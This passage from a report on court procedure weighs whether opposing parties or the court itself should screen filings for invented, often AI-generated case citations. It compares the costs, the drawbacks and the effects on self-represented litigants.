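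Clear instructions would help too. Liu and colleagues note that court guides for self-represented people, such as one from New Jersey dated December 2024, don't mention AI, invented cases or the penalties for citing them. They argue that if penalties rise and checking remains expensive, these litigants may give up on AI altogether while parties with lawyers continue to benefit from it.

### Central screening or checks by the parties

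Courts have traditionally relied on each side to find the other's mistakes. Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* quotes a Florida appeals court that told filers in *Hessert* (2026) to point out their opponents' false citations in a response or a separate motion. Opposing lawyers are well placed to do this because they know the subject, want to find errors, and have to read the main cases anyway to write a reply.

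But the method fails when there is no opponent, as in a default judgment, or when the opponent can't afford the databases. It also failed in *Withers*, where both sides cited invented cases. And the innocent side has to pay for the checking first. Checking all 1,200 citations in the example by hand would take the opposing lawyers 100 hours, which would cost $57,500 at the hourly rate in *Flycatcher*. A court that screens centrally can look up each citation once, using the same databases for everyone, and its staff would spend at most 11.5 hours reviewing the flags.

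Central screening has drawbacks as well. Taxpayers would pay for work that the filer should have done, and some lawyers might stop checking because they expect the court to do it. Courts can limit both problems by treating a false citation as a breach of the filer's duty even if the software catches it, and by charging repeat offenders for the staff's time. A court can stay neutral while reporting that a cited case doesn't exist, but looking for weaknesses in one side's reading of a real case is the opponent's job.

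Courts can check that every authority cited in every filing exists, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of the law. They can leave the parties to argue about what the authorities mean, provided that both sides have competent lawyers. When one side has no lawyer or doesn't appear, the judge or a clerk has to read the decisive authorities more carefully, since nobody else is likely to notice a misrepresentation.
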